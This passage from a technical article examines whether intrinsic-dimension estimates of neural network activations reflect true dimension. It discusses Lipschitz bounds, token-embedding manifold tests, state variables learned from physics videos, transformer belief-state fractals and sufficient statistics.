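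The theorem still holds, because its proof only needs a fixed stretching factor in a small region around each point. Standard attention meets this weaker condition, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. In real networks, normalisation layers also keep the inputs to attention within a radius set by the trained weights, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023). The stretching factor then grows no faster than $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. On real text in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times as long roughly doubled it.

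Normalising a vector by dividing it by its length is not Lipschitz near zero, because two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions end up far apart. In practice, networks add a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root when they compute the divisor. Apart from any learned rescaling, this limits the stretching to a finite factor of about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 316 when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$.

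Schulte and Rügamer list some exceptions, such as gating that sends a token to the few sub-networks with the highest scores. The output can jump when the choice of sub-networks changes. But this shouldn't allow the dimension to rise either, as long as the layer is Lipschitz within each choice. There are finitely many choices, and the Hausdorff dimension of a finite union of pieces is that of its highest-dimensional piece.

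A more serious gap is that the theorem covers the whole sequence but not a single token, because a token's new activation vector depends on other tokens as well as on its own previous vector. If each of 20 tokens has one independent continuous coordinate, the last token's cloud starts with dimension 1 but could have dimension 20 after one attention layer.

Schulte and Rügamer used last tokens for language models, as Cheng and colleagues had done. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the rise in those models, although Schulte and Rügamer present it as the same contradiction. For vision transformers they used the class token, an extra token that starts identical for every image. Its cloud begins as a single point with dimension 0, so its true dimension must rise for it to carry any continuous information about the image. The contradiction is much clearer in convolutional networks, where researchers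 measured whole layers.

### Why the true dimension in a language model is zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer give a second argument that does cover single tokens. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of each length. You could list every prompt of one token, then every prompt of two tokens, and so on. If the model is deterministic, each position in each prompt has one activation vector in a given layer, so you could list all the vectors too.

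A set that you can list in this way has Hausdorff dimension 0, like the fractions between 0 and 1. The pointwise dimension is also 0. If a particular activation vector $y$ occurs with probability $c$, every ball around it has a probability of at least $c$, however small the ball. So

$$0 \le \frac{\log \mu(B(y,r))}{\log r} \le \frac{\log c}{\log r} \to 0$$

Strictly speaking, then, the true dimension is 0 in every layer, so estimates of 10 and 40 are both wrong. But no realistic sample is large enough to show this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible passages of 20 tokens, and researchers typically sample around 10,000 of them.

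Digital images are also finite in number, because each pixel has a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt them because pixels approximate light, which varies continuously, while there is no smooth path from one word to another. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the dimension of an image collection an idealisation. A similar idealisation can be useful for text. For example, the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied are whole numbers, but the model represents them along a smooth curve. The zero result means that the estimates can't be literally true, but a language model's activations could still resemble a low-dimensional shape at distances larger than the gaps between them.

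### What pushes the estimates up

Schulte and Rügamer also investigated why the estimates rise. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia and applied GRIDE at six scales, from neighbours 1 and 2 to neighbours 32 and 64. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved closer to 1.

For example, suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11. The ratio is 1.1, and this point alone would give a TwoNN estimate of 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio drops to 1.05 and the estimate rises to 20.5.

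They then considered several possible causes:

- **The number of units.** This can't explain the rise in the language models, since every layer has 4,096 units.
- **The angles between activation vectors.** The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. It changed little between layers.
- **The length of the vectors.** Lengths grew along with the neighbour distances in the language models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model moves last-token vectors apart as it adds the context of each prompt.

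Longer vectors are not a general explanation for the rise either. If every vector doubles in length, the estimate stays the same, and in the convolutional networks the vectors tended to get shorter from layer to layer.

The closest match was with the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, found from the covariance eigenvalues, the entropy is

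$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Variance spread evenly over $D$ directions gives an entropy of $\log D$. In language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect the spread of variance over straight directions, a form of linear dimension.

Earlier experiments conflict with the strongest version of this idea. Ansuini and colleagues' artificial Gaussian cloud had the same covariances as the real activations, and therefore the same entropy, but TwoNN gave it a far higher dimension. Training also changed the TwoNN profile of VGG-16 much more than its linear profile. So the spread of variance alone can't determine the estimate. But a layer can raise both the entropy and the estimate by stretching the directions in which the cloud is thin.

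### A thin sheet

A flat sheet has a true dimension of 2, but if it is 1 unit long and 0.01 wide, with points about 0.05 apart, its estimated dimension is about 1. At that spacing, a point's neighbours all lie along the length of the sheet, so doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours. If a layer stretches the short side a hundredfold, the sheet becomes a square and neighbours lie in every direction across it. The estimate then rises to about 2, and the entropy rises from about 0.001 to 0.69, though the true dimension is still 2. With only about 20 points, both estimates of the dimension would be rough.

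The strongest reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that the theorem concerns the limit as distance goes to zero, while an estimate describes the distances between points in the sample. A layer can therefore raise the estimate without adding a dimension. For a Lipschitz layer with $L = 100$, the denominator $\log\rho + \log L$ in the proof is zero at $\rho = 0.01$, so the inequality places no limit on the dimension there. Even at $\rho = 10^{-20}$, the right side of the inequality still differs by about 11% from its value without $L$.

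With more data, the estimate for the thin sheet would eventually reach 2. A hundred points would typically be 0.01 apart, and 10,000 would be 0.001 apart, well below the sheet's width. In higher dimensions, the number of points needed quickly becomes impossible to collect. If the cloud had ten sides of length 1 and ten of length 0.01, you would need $10^{20}$ points to reach a spacing of even 0.01.

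The reply explains how estimates can rise, but if it is right, they are not the true dimension. They depend on both the point cloud and the neighbourhood scale, which makes layers harder to compare. A point's tenth-nearest neighbour may be a different input in each layer, and it may be close for a different reason. Comparisons are safer if the estimate is stable over many scales in both layers.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that any reliable estimator should at least give values that do not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. On the thin sheet, an estimator could meet this requirement only by counting a variation of 0.01 as a full dimension, and it would then have trouble ignoring noise of the same size. A rising estimate may be useful if you want to know which variations are large enough to affect a network's later layers.

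### Brightness and the early rise

Ansuini and colleagues explain the early rise similarly. They propose that a few strong but irrelevant features, such as overall brightness, dominate the differences between raw images and make the estimate too low. The early layers remove these features, so smaller differences now affect which images are neighbours, and the estimate rises.

This is why they added random brightness to images of handwritten digits, which lowered the estimate for the raw images from about 13 to 3 and made a small network's profile rise before it fell. Each image $x_i$ became

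$$x_i^* = x_i + \lambda\,\xi_i\,\mathbf 1$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is 100, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, so every pixel in an image changes by the same amount. The network still classified about 98% of new images correctly.

The added brightness is an extra independent variable, so it can't have removed ten true dimensions. If the original images had 13 dimensions, the new ones would normally have 14. A layer could undo the change with a Lipschitz map that subtracts each image's average brightness, and the true dimension would then fall while the estimate rose.

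Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs of koalas. They subtracted the average pixel value from each image and divided by the standard deviation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast. This can't add dimensions unless some images are uniform, yet the estimated dimension rose from 24.9 to 72.2 with one version of their method and from 45.0 to 70.0 with another.

These results make Ansuini and colleagues' explanation plausible for large image classifiers, although their experiment used only a small network and images of digits. A direct test would train a large classifier on photographs normalised in this way and check whether the early rise shrinks. The explanation may not apply to language models, whose inputs have no obvious equivalent of brightness.

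### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

The estimators also assume that the cloud looks like flat space around each point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), using the token vectors in the embedding tables of four language models, before any layer has processed them.

For each token, they counted how many others lie within a distance $r$ and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$. Near a point on a smooth manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser model, a fibre bundle, in which some directions are visible only at short distances. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as $r$ grows, as it does from 2 to 1 for the thin sheet, but it can't rise.

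| Model | Tokens | Tokens that failed the manifold test | Median slope at short distances | Median slope at long distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

In GPT-2, 12 tokens also failed the looser test at short distances and 7 at long ones. Mistral had one failure at short distances and two at long ones, Llemma had one, at long distances, and Pythia had none. Many of the tokens that failed the manifold test were fragments of words or could appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the embeddings do not form a manifold, or that any manifold through them must be very sharply curved in places. *The structure of the token space for large language models*, which Robinson and Dey wrote with Shauna Sweet in 2024, instead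 describes the embeddings as a stratified manifold, made of pieces that can have different dimensions.

Only about 0.1% of tokens failed the manifold test. That is enough to reject the hypothesis that all the tokens lie on a single smooth manifold, but passing the test is not evidence that the other tokens lie on one. The test is also valid only at distances that are small compared with the curvature, and Robinson and colleagues chose this limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

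The very high slopes are hard to interpret as dimensions. In Llemma, a slope of 4,096 would take the count from 1 token to all 32,016 while the distance grew by only 0.25%. Such a slope may mean only that most tokens are almost equally far apart. But the large drop in slope with distance supports the view that a single number can't describe these clouds at every scale.

### Which published findings survive?

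An estimate that isn't the true dimension still measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, at distances similar to the gaps between sampled points. It is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud of points extends further than those gaps, although edges and uneven density also affect it.

Many comparisons between networks still hold on this reading. For example, Brown and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowers the last-layer estimate, and that the estimate drops when a network suddenly starts to generalise. The theorem doesn't contradict these results, because one network's last layer is not a function of another's, or of its own earlier state during training. The results are still correlations between performance and the arrangement of neighbours. Cheng and colleagues' probes also still show which layers contain information about grammar and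 meaning, since the probes don't depend on a dimension estimate.

For some theories, the estimate may even be more useful than the true dimension. Konz and Mazurowski's limit on the loss depends on how quickly the gaps between activation vectors shrink as you add training examples. On the thin sheet, the gaps shrink as they would on a line until there are about 100 points, so up to then a dimension of 1 predicts the gaps better than the true value of 2. The same reasoning may apply to Sharma and Kaplan's formula for the benefit of larger networks, because a network with a finite number of parameters also divides the cloud into pieces of a finite size.

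The claim that early layers of image classifiers expand the dimension is false if it refers to the true dimension. Those layers may make existing variations large enough for the estimator to detect. The estimate's fall in later layers is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't prove that the network has discarded any variables. If a layer squeezed the square back into a thin sheet, the estimate would fall from 2 to 1, although you could still recover both coordinates exactly.

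## Does the estimate match when the true variables are known?

One way to test an estimate is to use a system whose variables are already known. For example, a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, called its state variables, completely determine how it will swing next. If a network learns to predict a system, the intrinsic dimension of its activations should be about equal to the system's number of state variables.

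### Pendulums, lava lamps and fire

In 2022 Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried this on videos of nine physical systems. Each frame had 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values, or 49,152 numbers in total. Their method had three steps:

1. Train a network on pairs of consecutive frames to predict the frames that follow. It needs two frames because a single one doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The first half of the network compresses the frames into a shorter list of activations, called a latent vector, and the second half turns this into the predicted frames.
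2. Apply the Levina-Bickel estimator to the latent vectors.
3. Train a second network that squeezes the latent vectors through a layer with only as many units as the system has dimensions. The activations of these few units are the system's candidate state variables.

Kuang Huang, one of the researchers, also gives estimates made directly from the images, without a network, in *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data* (2023).

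| System | True number | Estimate from images | Estimate from latent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc moving in a circle (simulated) | 2 | 3.67 | 2.19 |
| Spiral chemical wave (simulated) | 2 | 2.20 | 2.16 |
| Single pendulum (simulated) | 2 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Rigid double pendulum (filmed) | 4 | 7.08 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick, with two pivoting arms (filmed) | 4 | 11.47 | 4.89 |
| Elastic double pendulum (simulated) | 6 | 7.55 | 5.34 |
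| Air dancer, a fan-blown figure (filmed) | unknown | 8.09 | 7.57 |
| Lava lamp (filmed) | unknown | 7.99 | 7.89 |
| Fire (filmed) | unknown | 20.10 | 24.70 |

The rigid double pendulum has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. In the elastic version, a spring replaces the first arm, which adds two more, the spring's stretch and the speed at which it stretches.

For all six systems with a known answer, estimates from the latent vectors were closer to the true number of variables than estimates from the images. The estimates for the three systems with two variables were almost exactly right. The other three all round to 5, although the true numbers are 4, 4 and 6. The method can therefore distinguish a simple system from a more complicated one, but in this test it could not reliably distinguish four variables from six.

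In the university's announcement, Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, said the team thought 4.7 was "close enough" for the double pendulum (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The team used four units in the second network, and its long-term predictions were more stable than those made from the longer latent vectors. This supports four as a workable number, but someone with only the estimate would probably have chosen five.

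The errors could also come from the network failing to learn some of the variables, but this seems unlikely for the double pendulum. The network's predictions of the two arm angles were off by about 0.9 and 1.6 degrees on average, while repeating the last frame would have given errors of about 8 and 18 degrees. The latent vectors must therefore contain information about how the arms are moving as well as where they are.

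The choice of estimator mattered too. Chen and colleagues tried four others on the same latent vectors. All five gave between 2.00 and 2.05 for the single pendulum, but they ranged from 2.2 to 6.3 for the disc and from 4.0 to 5.3 for the elastic double pendulum. Chen and colleagues could tell which estimator was most accurate only because they knew the true dimensions. Levina-Bickel had the smallest average error, 0.44, and the correlation dimension was off by 1.22 on average.

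### A second attempt at the same videos

Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, repeated Chen and colleagues' method on the same nine systems, using latent vectors with 64 coordinates. They also tested their own network, TIDE, which they trained to keep its latent vectors from changing abruptly between frames. For TIDE they used the DANCo estimator instead of Levina-Bickel. Both methods were again accurate for the systems with two variables. The results for the others were:

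| System | True number | Chen and colleagues | Repeat of their method | TIDE with DANCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 7.57 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 7.89 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24.70 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

TIDE's estimates round to the correct dimension for every system whose dimension is known. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smoother latent vectors, but they changed the network and the estimator at the same time. To separate the two effects, they would need to run both estimators on both networks.

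For the systems with no known answer, the estimates differ by up to a factor of three. It isn't clear that a fire has a definite number of state variables. The temperature and flow of the gas vary from place to place, so the number depends on how much detail you want to predict. The original estimate for fire was also higher for the latent vectors than for the images. Ordinary layers can't raise the true dimension, so at least one of those estimates must be wrong. The fire and lava lamp videos are also each one continuous recording, so neighbouring points may be close only because the frames are close in time.

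Chavelli et al. (2024) object that Chen and colleagues' method relies on an estimator that ignores physics and returns a fractional number of variables. The fraction isn't a problem in itself, but a physical constraint might help to choose between 4 and 5. For example, each moving part of a pendulum contributes a position and a velocity, so the total should be even.

### The right number of the wrong variables

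Even a correct estimate doesn't identify the variables. When Chen and colleagues restarted their program, it found the same number of variables but different ones each time. For the double pendulum, two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. In a commentary on the study, *Learning state variables for physical systems*, Kramer adds that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to work out what they mean.

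Counting dimensions doesn't identify the variables, because the dimension is still 2 if you replace two variables with any two smooth functions of them that preserve all the information. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the method, they observed that the variables it finds can also jump suddenly while the pendulum swings smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise found that the state space was highly disorganised unless the researchers constrained the network to keep it smooth.

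Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, avoid a separate dimension estimator. They train a network to compress a short window of past frames, $X$, and a window of future frames, $Y$, into short vectors $Z_X$ and $Z_Y$. Training minimises

$$I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) - \beta\, I(Z_X;Z_Y)$$

where $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information, the amount that knowing $A$ tells you about $B$. The first two terms penalise the network for keeping details of the frames. The third rewards it for keeping whatever connects the past to the future, and $\beta$ sets the balance. In a simpler version that compresses only the past, a very large $\beta$ makes the compressed vector a sufficient statistic for the future.

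The researchers varied the number of coordinates in the short vectors and used the data to determine how many were needed. For 1,000 simulated videos of a single pendulum, the method gave two. When they plotted the vectors, the direction from the centre matched the pendulum's angle and the distance from the centre matched its angular velocity. This is a stronger result than an estimate of 2 alone, because it also shows that the angle returns to its starting value after a full turn. A flat square and the surface of a sphere also have dimension 2, but their shapes are different. The researchers chose a simple system so they could check the answer by eye, and the same check would be much harder with four or six variables.

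### Position and direction in a maze

*Predictive learning extracts latent space representations from sensory observations*, a 2019 preprint by Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, studies a simulated agent that wanders at random around a square room with coloured walls. Five sensors report the distance and colour of the wall in front of it. A recurrent network, which updates its activations at each step using their previous values, receives these readings and the agent's movements and is trained to predict the next readings. It never receives the agent's position. Three variables determine the readings: the agent's two position coordinates and its direction.

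The researchers used five estimators, including DANCo, the correlation dimension and a spanning-tree method, to track the intrinsic dimension of the network's activity during training. It fell to about 5, two more than the number of true variables, while the participation ratio rose to about 16, close to the participation ratio of the sensor readings the network had to produce.

Recanatesi and colleagues say they can't fully explain the estimate of 5, but suggest that the network may also represent the agent's movements. A choice between nine possible movements adds no continuous dimension, though it could raise an estimate made at larger distances. The position coordinates are also discrete, since the agent moves on a grid, so even the expected value of 3 is an idealisation. Because the network is recurrent, its activity may also reflect earlier readings, which could add variation beyond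 the agent's current state.

The researchers used a different test to identify the variables. They found the linear directions with the most variance and compared them with the known variables. The first three matched the agent's position, and the next two matched its heading. Early in training, the leading directions mostly reflected the average colour of the walls.

To check whether prediction was responsible for the drop in dimension, the researchers trained 100 networks to predict the next readings and 100 to reproduce the current ones. The dimension fell only in the networks that predicted. Their explanation is that a network can predict the next readings by copying the current ones and adding the change caused by the agent's movement. Reproducing the current readings requires only copying, but working out the change requires information about where the agent is and which way it is going.

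This control shows that the training task affects the estimate, but the true dimension may not have differed between the two groups. The current readings are a function of the agent's position and direction, so a network that only copies them also needs no more than three continuous variables. Prediction may have made the same variables easier to detect by making them account for more of the distance between activation vectors.

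The published version of the study is *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*. A later paper, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), examines how the result depends on how far ahead the network predicts and how many layers it has.

### Belief states

In the examples so far, the network can work out the system's state from one or two observations or a short history. In other systems, the state often stays uncertain, so the best predictor has to track probabilities.

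A hidden Markov process is a simple model of this situation. It moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and has three hidden states, one for each place in the pattern. If you start without knowing your place in the pattern, each state has probability 1/3. If you then see a 1, it could be the fixed 1, which had probability 1/3, or a random bit that happened to be 1, which had probability 1/6. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that a random bit comes next. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random bit, because the only alternative was the fixed 0, so you now know your place in the pattern.

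The list of probabilities at each point is the observer's belief state. Let $\eta$ be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting token $x$. After seeing $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives the joint probability of each new state and the token, and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

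The belief state is a sufficient statistic for predicting the future. Once you know the hidden state $s$, earlier tokens tell you nothing more about later ones, so

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_s \eta_s\, P(\text{future} \mid s)$$

The right-hand side depends on the past only through $\eta$, so $\eta$ is a sufficient statistic. It is minimal if different belief states always give different predictions for the future.

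### Why updating beliefs can produce a fractal

With three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so you can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. For each token, the formula above maps every point in the triangle to its updated position.

These moves typically bring points closer together, because two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same tokens gradually come to agree. With three possible tokens, the latest token determines which of three smaller regions of the triangle contains the belief state. The token before it determines which of three still smaller regions within that one. If an observer can never become certain of the process's state, this subdivision goes on forever. The Cantor set arises in the same way from two moves, one that shrinks an interval onto its left third and one onto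 its right third.

In *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020), Alexandra Jurgens and James Crutchfield show that the set of belief states is the attractor of an iterated function system. Such an attractor, which is often fractal, is the set that remains when you apply a fixed collection of functions over and over.

Their second paper, *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), gives the dimension of these sets a practical meaning. Divide the triangle into boxes of side $\varepsilon$, and let $H(\varepsilon)$ be the average number of bits needed to record which box the belief state is in. The information dimension is the rate at which this number grows as the boxes shrink:

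$$d_I = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{H(\varepsilon)}{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The dimension therefore measures how much extra memory an observer needs to predict more precisely. If the dimension is 1.5, storing the belief state ten times as precisely takes about 5 more bits, since $1.5 \times \log_2 10$ is about 5.

You can calculate the dimension in a simple case. Suppose that each token provides $h$ bits of new information on average, and that each update shrinks distances by a factor of $2^\lambda$ in every direction. The last $n$ tokens then contain $nh$ bits and fix the belief state to within about $2^{-n\lambda}$. Dividing $nh$ by $n\lambda$ gives

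$$d_I = \frac{h}{\lambda}$$

For the Cantor set with equally likely moves, $h$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is $\log_2 3$, which gives the known dimension of 0.631. When updates shrink distances by different amounts in different directions, Jurgens and Crutchfield use a more general formula, the Lyapunov dimension.

Both formulas assume that the smaller regions don't overlap. If they do, different histories can lead to the same belief state, so the observer needs to store less. The Lyapunov dimension is then too high, sometimes far too high. In *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021), Jurgens and Crutchfield introduce a correction for this overlap.

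The dimension of the belief states can differ from the number of hidden states. The pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit has three hidden states, but only a finite number of belief states can occur, so their dimension is 0.

### A transformer that tracks beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks learn these belief states. They trained a small transformer to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, three tokens and a fractal set of belief states. For every possible input sequence, they calculated the correct belief state $b$ and recorded the transformer's final-layer activation vector $a$, which has 64 coordinates. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that best fit

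$$b \approx W a + c$$

The fitted points reproduced the fractal closely. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 from its correct position, on a scale where each probability runs from 0 to 1.

Regression can find patterns by chance when it has many coordinates, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did. A regression fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. These results are good evidence that the activations contain the belief states.

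However, the experiment does not test a dimension estimator. Shai and colleagues knew the correct belief states in advance and looked for a flat, two-dimensional projection that matched them. An estimator would use only the distances between activations across all 64 coordinates, so anything else the layer represents, such as position in the sequence, could change the result.

Small errors would also hide the fractal. If the model represents similar beliefs with an error of about 0.02, the errors fill in any smaller gaps. The gaps in the Cantor set are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and 1/81 wide in successive rounds, so only the first three rounds would remain visible. Below that scale the estimator would measure the shape of the errors, and above it there are too few rounds to establish a power law. The regression avoids this problem because it compares each point with its known position rather than relying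 on distances between neighbours.

An estimator could miss the belief states altogether in a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, which lie in a space of four linear dimensions. Because they are separate points, their intrinsic dimension is 0. If the activations form a tight cluster around each point, a nearest-neighbour estimate would measure the variation within the clusters and miss how the 36 belief states are arranged.

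The choice of layer matters here as well. Some of the 36 belief states predict the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues could not recover the full set from any single layer, but they could when they joined the activations from all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model had therefore kept information about later tokens, even though it was trained only to predict the next one. This information is useful because a difference that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one.

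These processes have only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the space of beliefs to have more dimensions than the layer has units, so a model would have to compress it. Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for language, so this regression can't be repeated there.

### Fractals in untrained networks

In a 2003 paper, Peter Tiňo and Barbara Hammer had already analyzed the fractal activity of untrained recurrent networks with small random weights. They showed that the dimension of the activity has limits that depend on the entropy of the input, much as the formula $h/\lambda$ does. The same reasoning applies to echo-state networks, in which the recurrent weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights are trained.

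A network with a single unit is enough to show how this happens. Suppose its activation $a_t$ follows the rule

$$a_{t+1} = \tfrac13 a_t + \tfrac23 x_t$$

where $x_t$ is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Each flip shrinks the range of possible activations onto its left or right third, so the activations settle onto the Cantor set and have dimension 0.631. But past flips are useless for predicting the next one. The correct belief state never changes, so it is a single point with dimension 0. The activity has a higher dimension because the unit stores past flips whether or not they are useful.

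So a fractal alone is not evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs. Shai and colleagues' result is stronger because the match with the correct belief states improved during training. They also mention later work that found the same belief states in trained recurrent networks, where it is especially important to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

### The position of a car

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a test that changes the activations directly. The researchers trained a model on images of a simulated car in a valley. The model predicts the next image from the car's position, its momentum, and a random push to the left or right.

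When the researchers plotted the activation vectors for images with the car in different positions, the points formed a curved string, with nearby car positions next to each other. They fitted a smooth curve to the points, and when they moved the activations along it, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between the points for two car positions, the images became garbled. Some of these lines crossed another part of the curve, and there the car suddenly appeared at the position corresponding to that part.

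Goodfire does not report a dimension estimate. The researchers chose a one-dimensional curve because they knew that position is a single variable and could see the string in the plot. The test shows that the model uses the curve to place the car in its predictions, which neither a dimension estimate nor a regression can show. But the test covers only position, and the car's full state also includes momentum. It would be easy to test the estimators on this model, since the answer should be 1 for position alone and 2 if the activations also include momentum.

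## What does a low estimate show about the summary statistics a network has learned?

Suppose that a network receives sets of 100 numbers. The numbers in each set are random draws from one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of this distribution differ from set to set, and the network has to infer them. The probability density of a set of $n$ draws is

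$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \mu,\sigma^2) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i x_i^2 - 2\mu\sum_i x_i + n\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This formula depends on the draws only through their sum and the sum of their squares, so these two numbers are a sufficient statistic for the mean and variance, however many draws there are. For example, the draws 1, 5 and 6 have the same sum (12) and the same sum of squares (62) as the draws 2, 3 and 7, so both sets support the same conclusions about $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The sample mean and variance are also sufficient, because you can calculate either pair from the other.

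Within a set, the draws vary independently around their mean, so the cloud of inputs has dimension 100. A layer that kept only the sufficient statistic would have dimension 2. If we assume at first that we know a hidden layer's true dimension, not just an estimate of it, what could we conclude from a dimension of 1, 2 or 5?

### If the dimension is 1

If the sets cover many combinations of mean and variance, the correct pairs of values fill a two-dimensional region. Lipschitz maps can't raise the dimension of a set, so no Lipschitz readout can recover both values exactly from one-dimensional activity. The layer may still have kept the mean, the variance or some mixture of them.

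The restriction to Lipschitz readouts is essential because a single number can store two others in alternate digits. For example, 0.1999 stores 0.19 and 0.99. Adding 0.0001 gives 0.2000, which unpacks to 0.20 and 0.00, so a tiny change in the stored number moves the second value from 0.99 to 0. With more digits, even smaller changes cause similar jumps. A Lipschitz readout can't reproduce them all, because its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A network's later layers are normally Lipschitz too, so they couldn't unpack the numbers exactly either.

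The network could still recover both numbers approximately. A readout that stretches distances fiftyfold can lay a line of length 1 back and forth across a square with sides of length 1, in rows about 0.02 apart. Every point in the square is then within about 0.01 of the line, so the recovered numbers could be quite accurate for most sets. Recovery would fail near the boundaries between rows, where similar pairs end up far apart on the line. Training seems unlikely to produce such a code, but a dimension of 1 doesn't rule it out.

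### If the dimension is 2

A layer with dimension 2 might contain the sample mean and variance, or it might contain just the first two draws and nothing about the other 98. The average of two draws typically misses the true mean by about $0.71\sigma$, while the average of all 100 misses it by about $0.1\sigma$, so a layer that kept only the first two draws would have lost most of the useful information.

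The largest and smallest draws are another pair of statistics with dimension 2. They are sufficient for a uniform distribution, where every value between two unknown limits is equally likely, but not for a normal one. The sample mean and variance are not sufficient for a uniform distribution. Which pair is sufficient therefore depends on the distribution the data came from, and you can't infer that distribution from the dimension of the activations.

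Some networks have dimension 2 before any training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, describe an architecture called Deep Sets, which other researchers had designed for inputs whose order doesn't matter. It applies one small network $\phi$ to each draw, adds up the results, and passes the total to a second small network $\rho$:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \rho\Big(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\Big)$$

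If $\phi$ outputs two numbers, the total has dimension at most 2. It is a sufficient statistic if $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$. If $\phi$ has random weights, the total normally still has dimension 2, but its two numbers are arbitrary.

### If the dimension is 5

Three extra dimensions may be detail the network didn't need. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, studied a nearly identical case. They trained a small transformer to predict the next draw in sequences of normal draws, where each sequence had its own mean and variance. A linear probe recovered both sufficient statistics from the last activation vector, which has 128 numbers. It also worked when they drew the means and variances from a different range than in training.

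The network kept more than these two statistics. After ten draws, a probe could recover the tenth draw perfectly, but the other nine only roughly. The layer therefore seems to have at least three continuous dimensions, for the mean, the variance and the latest draw. The latest draw is irrelevant once you know the two statistics. It is probably there because a transformer builds each activation vector from the input at that position.

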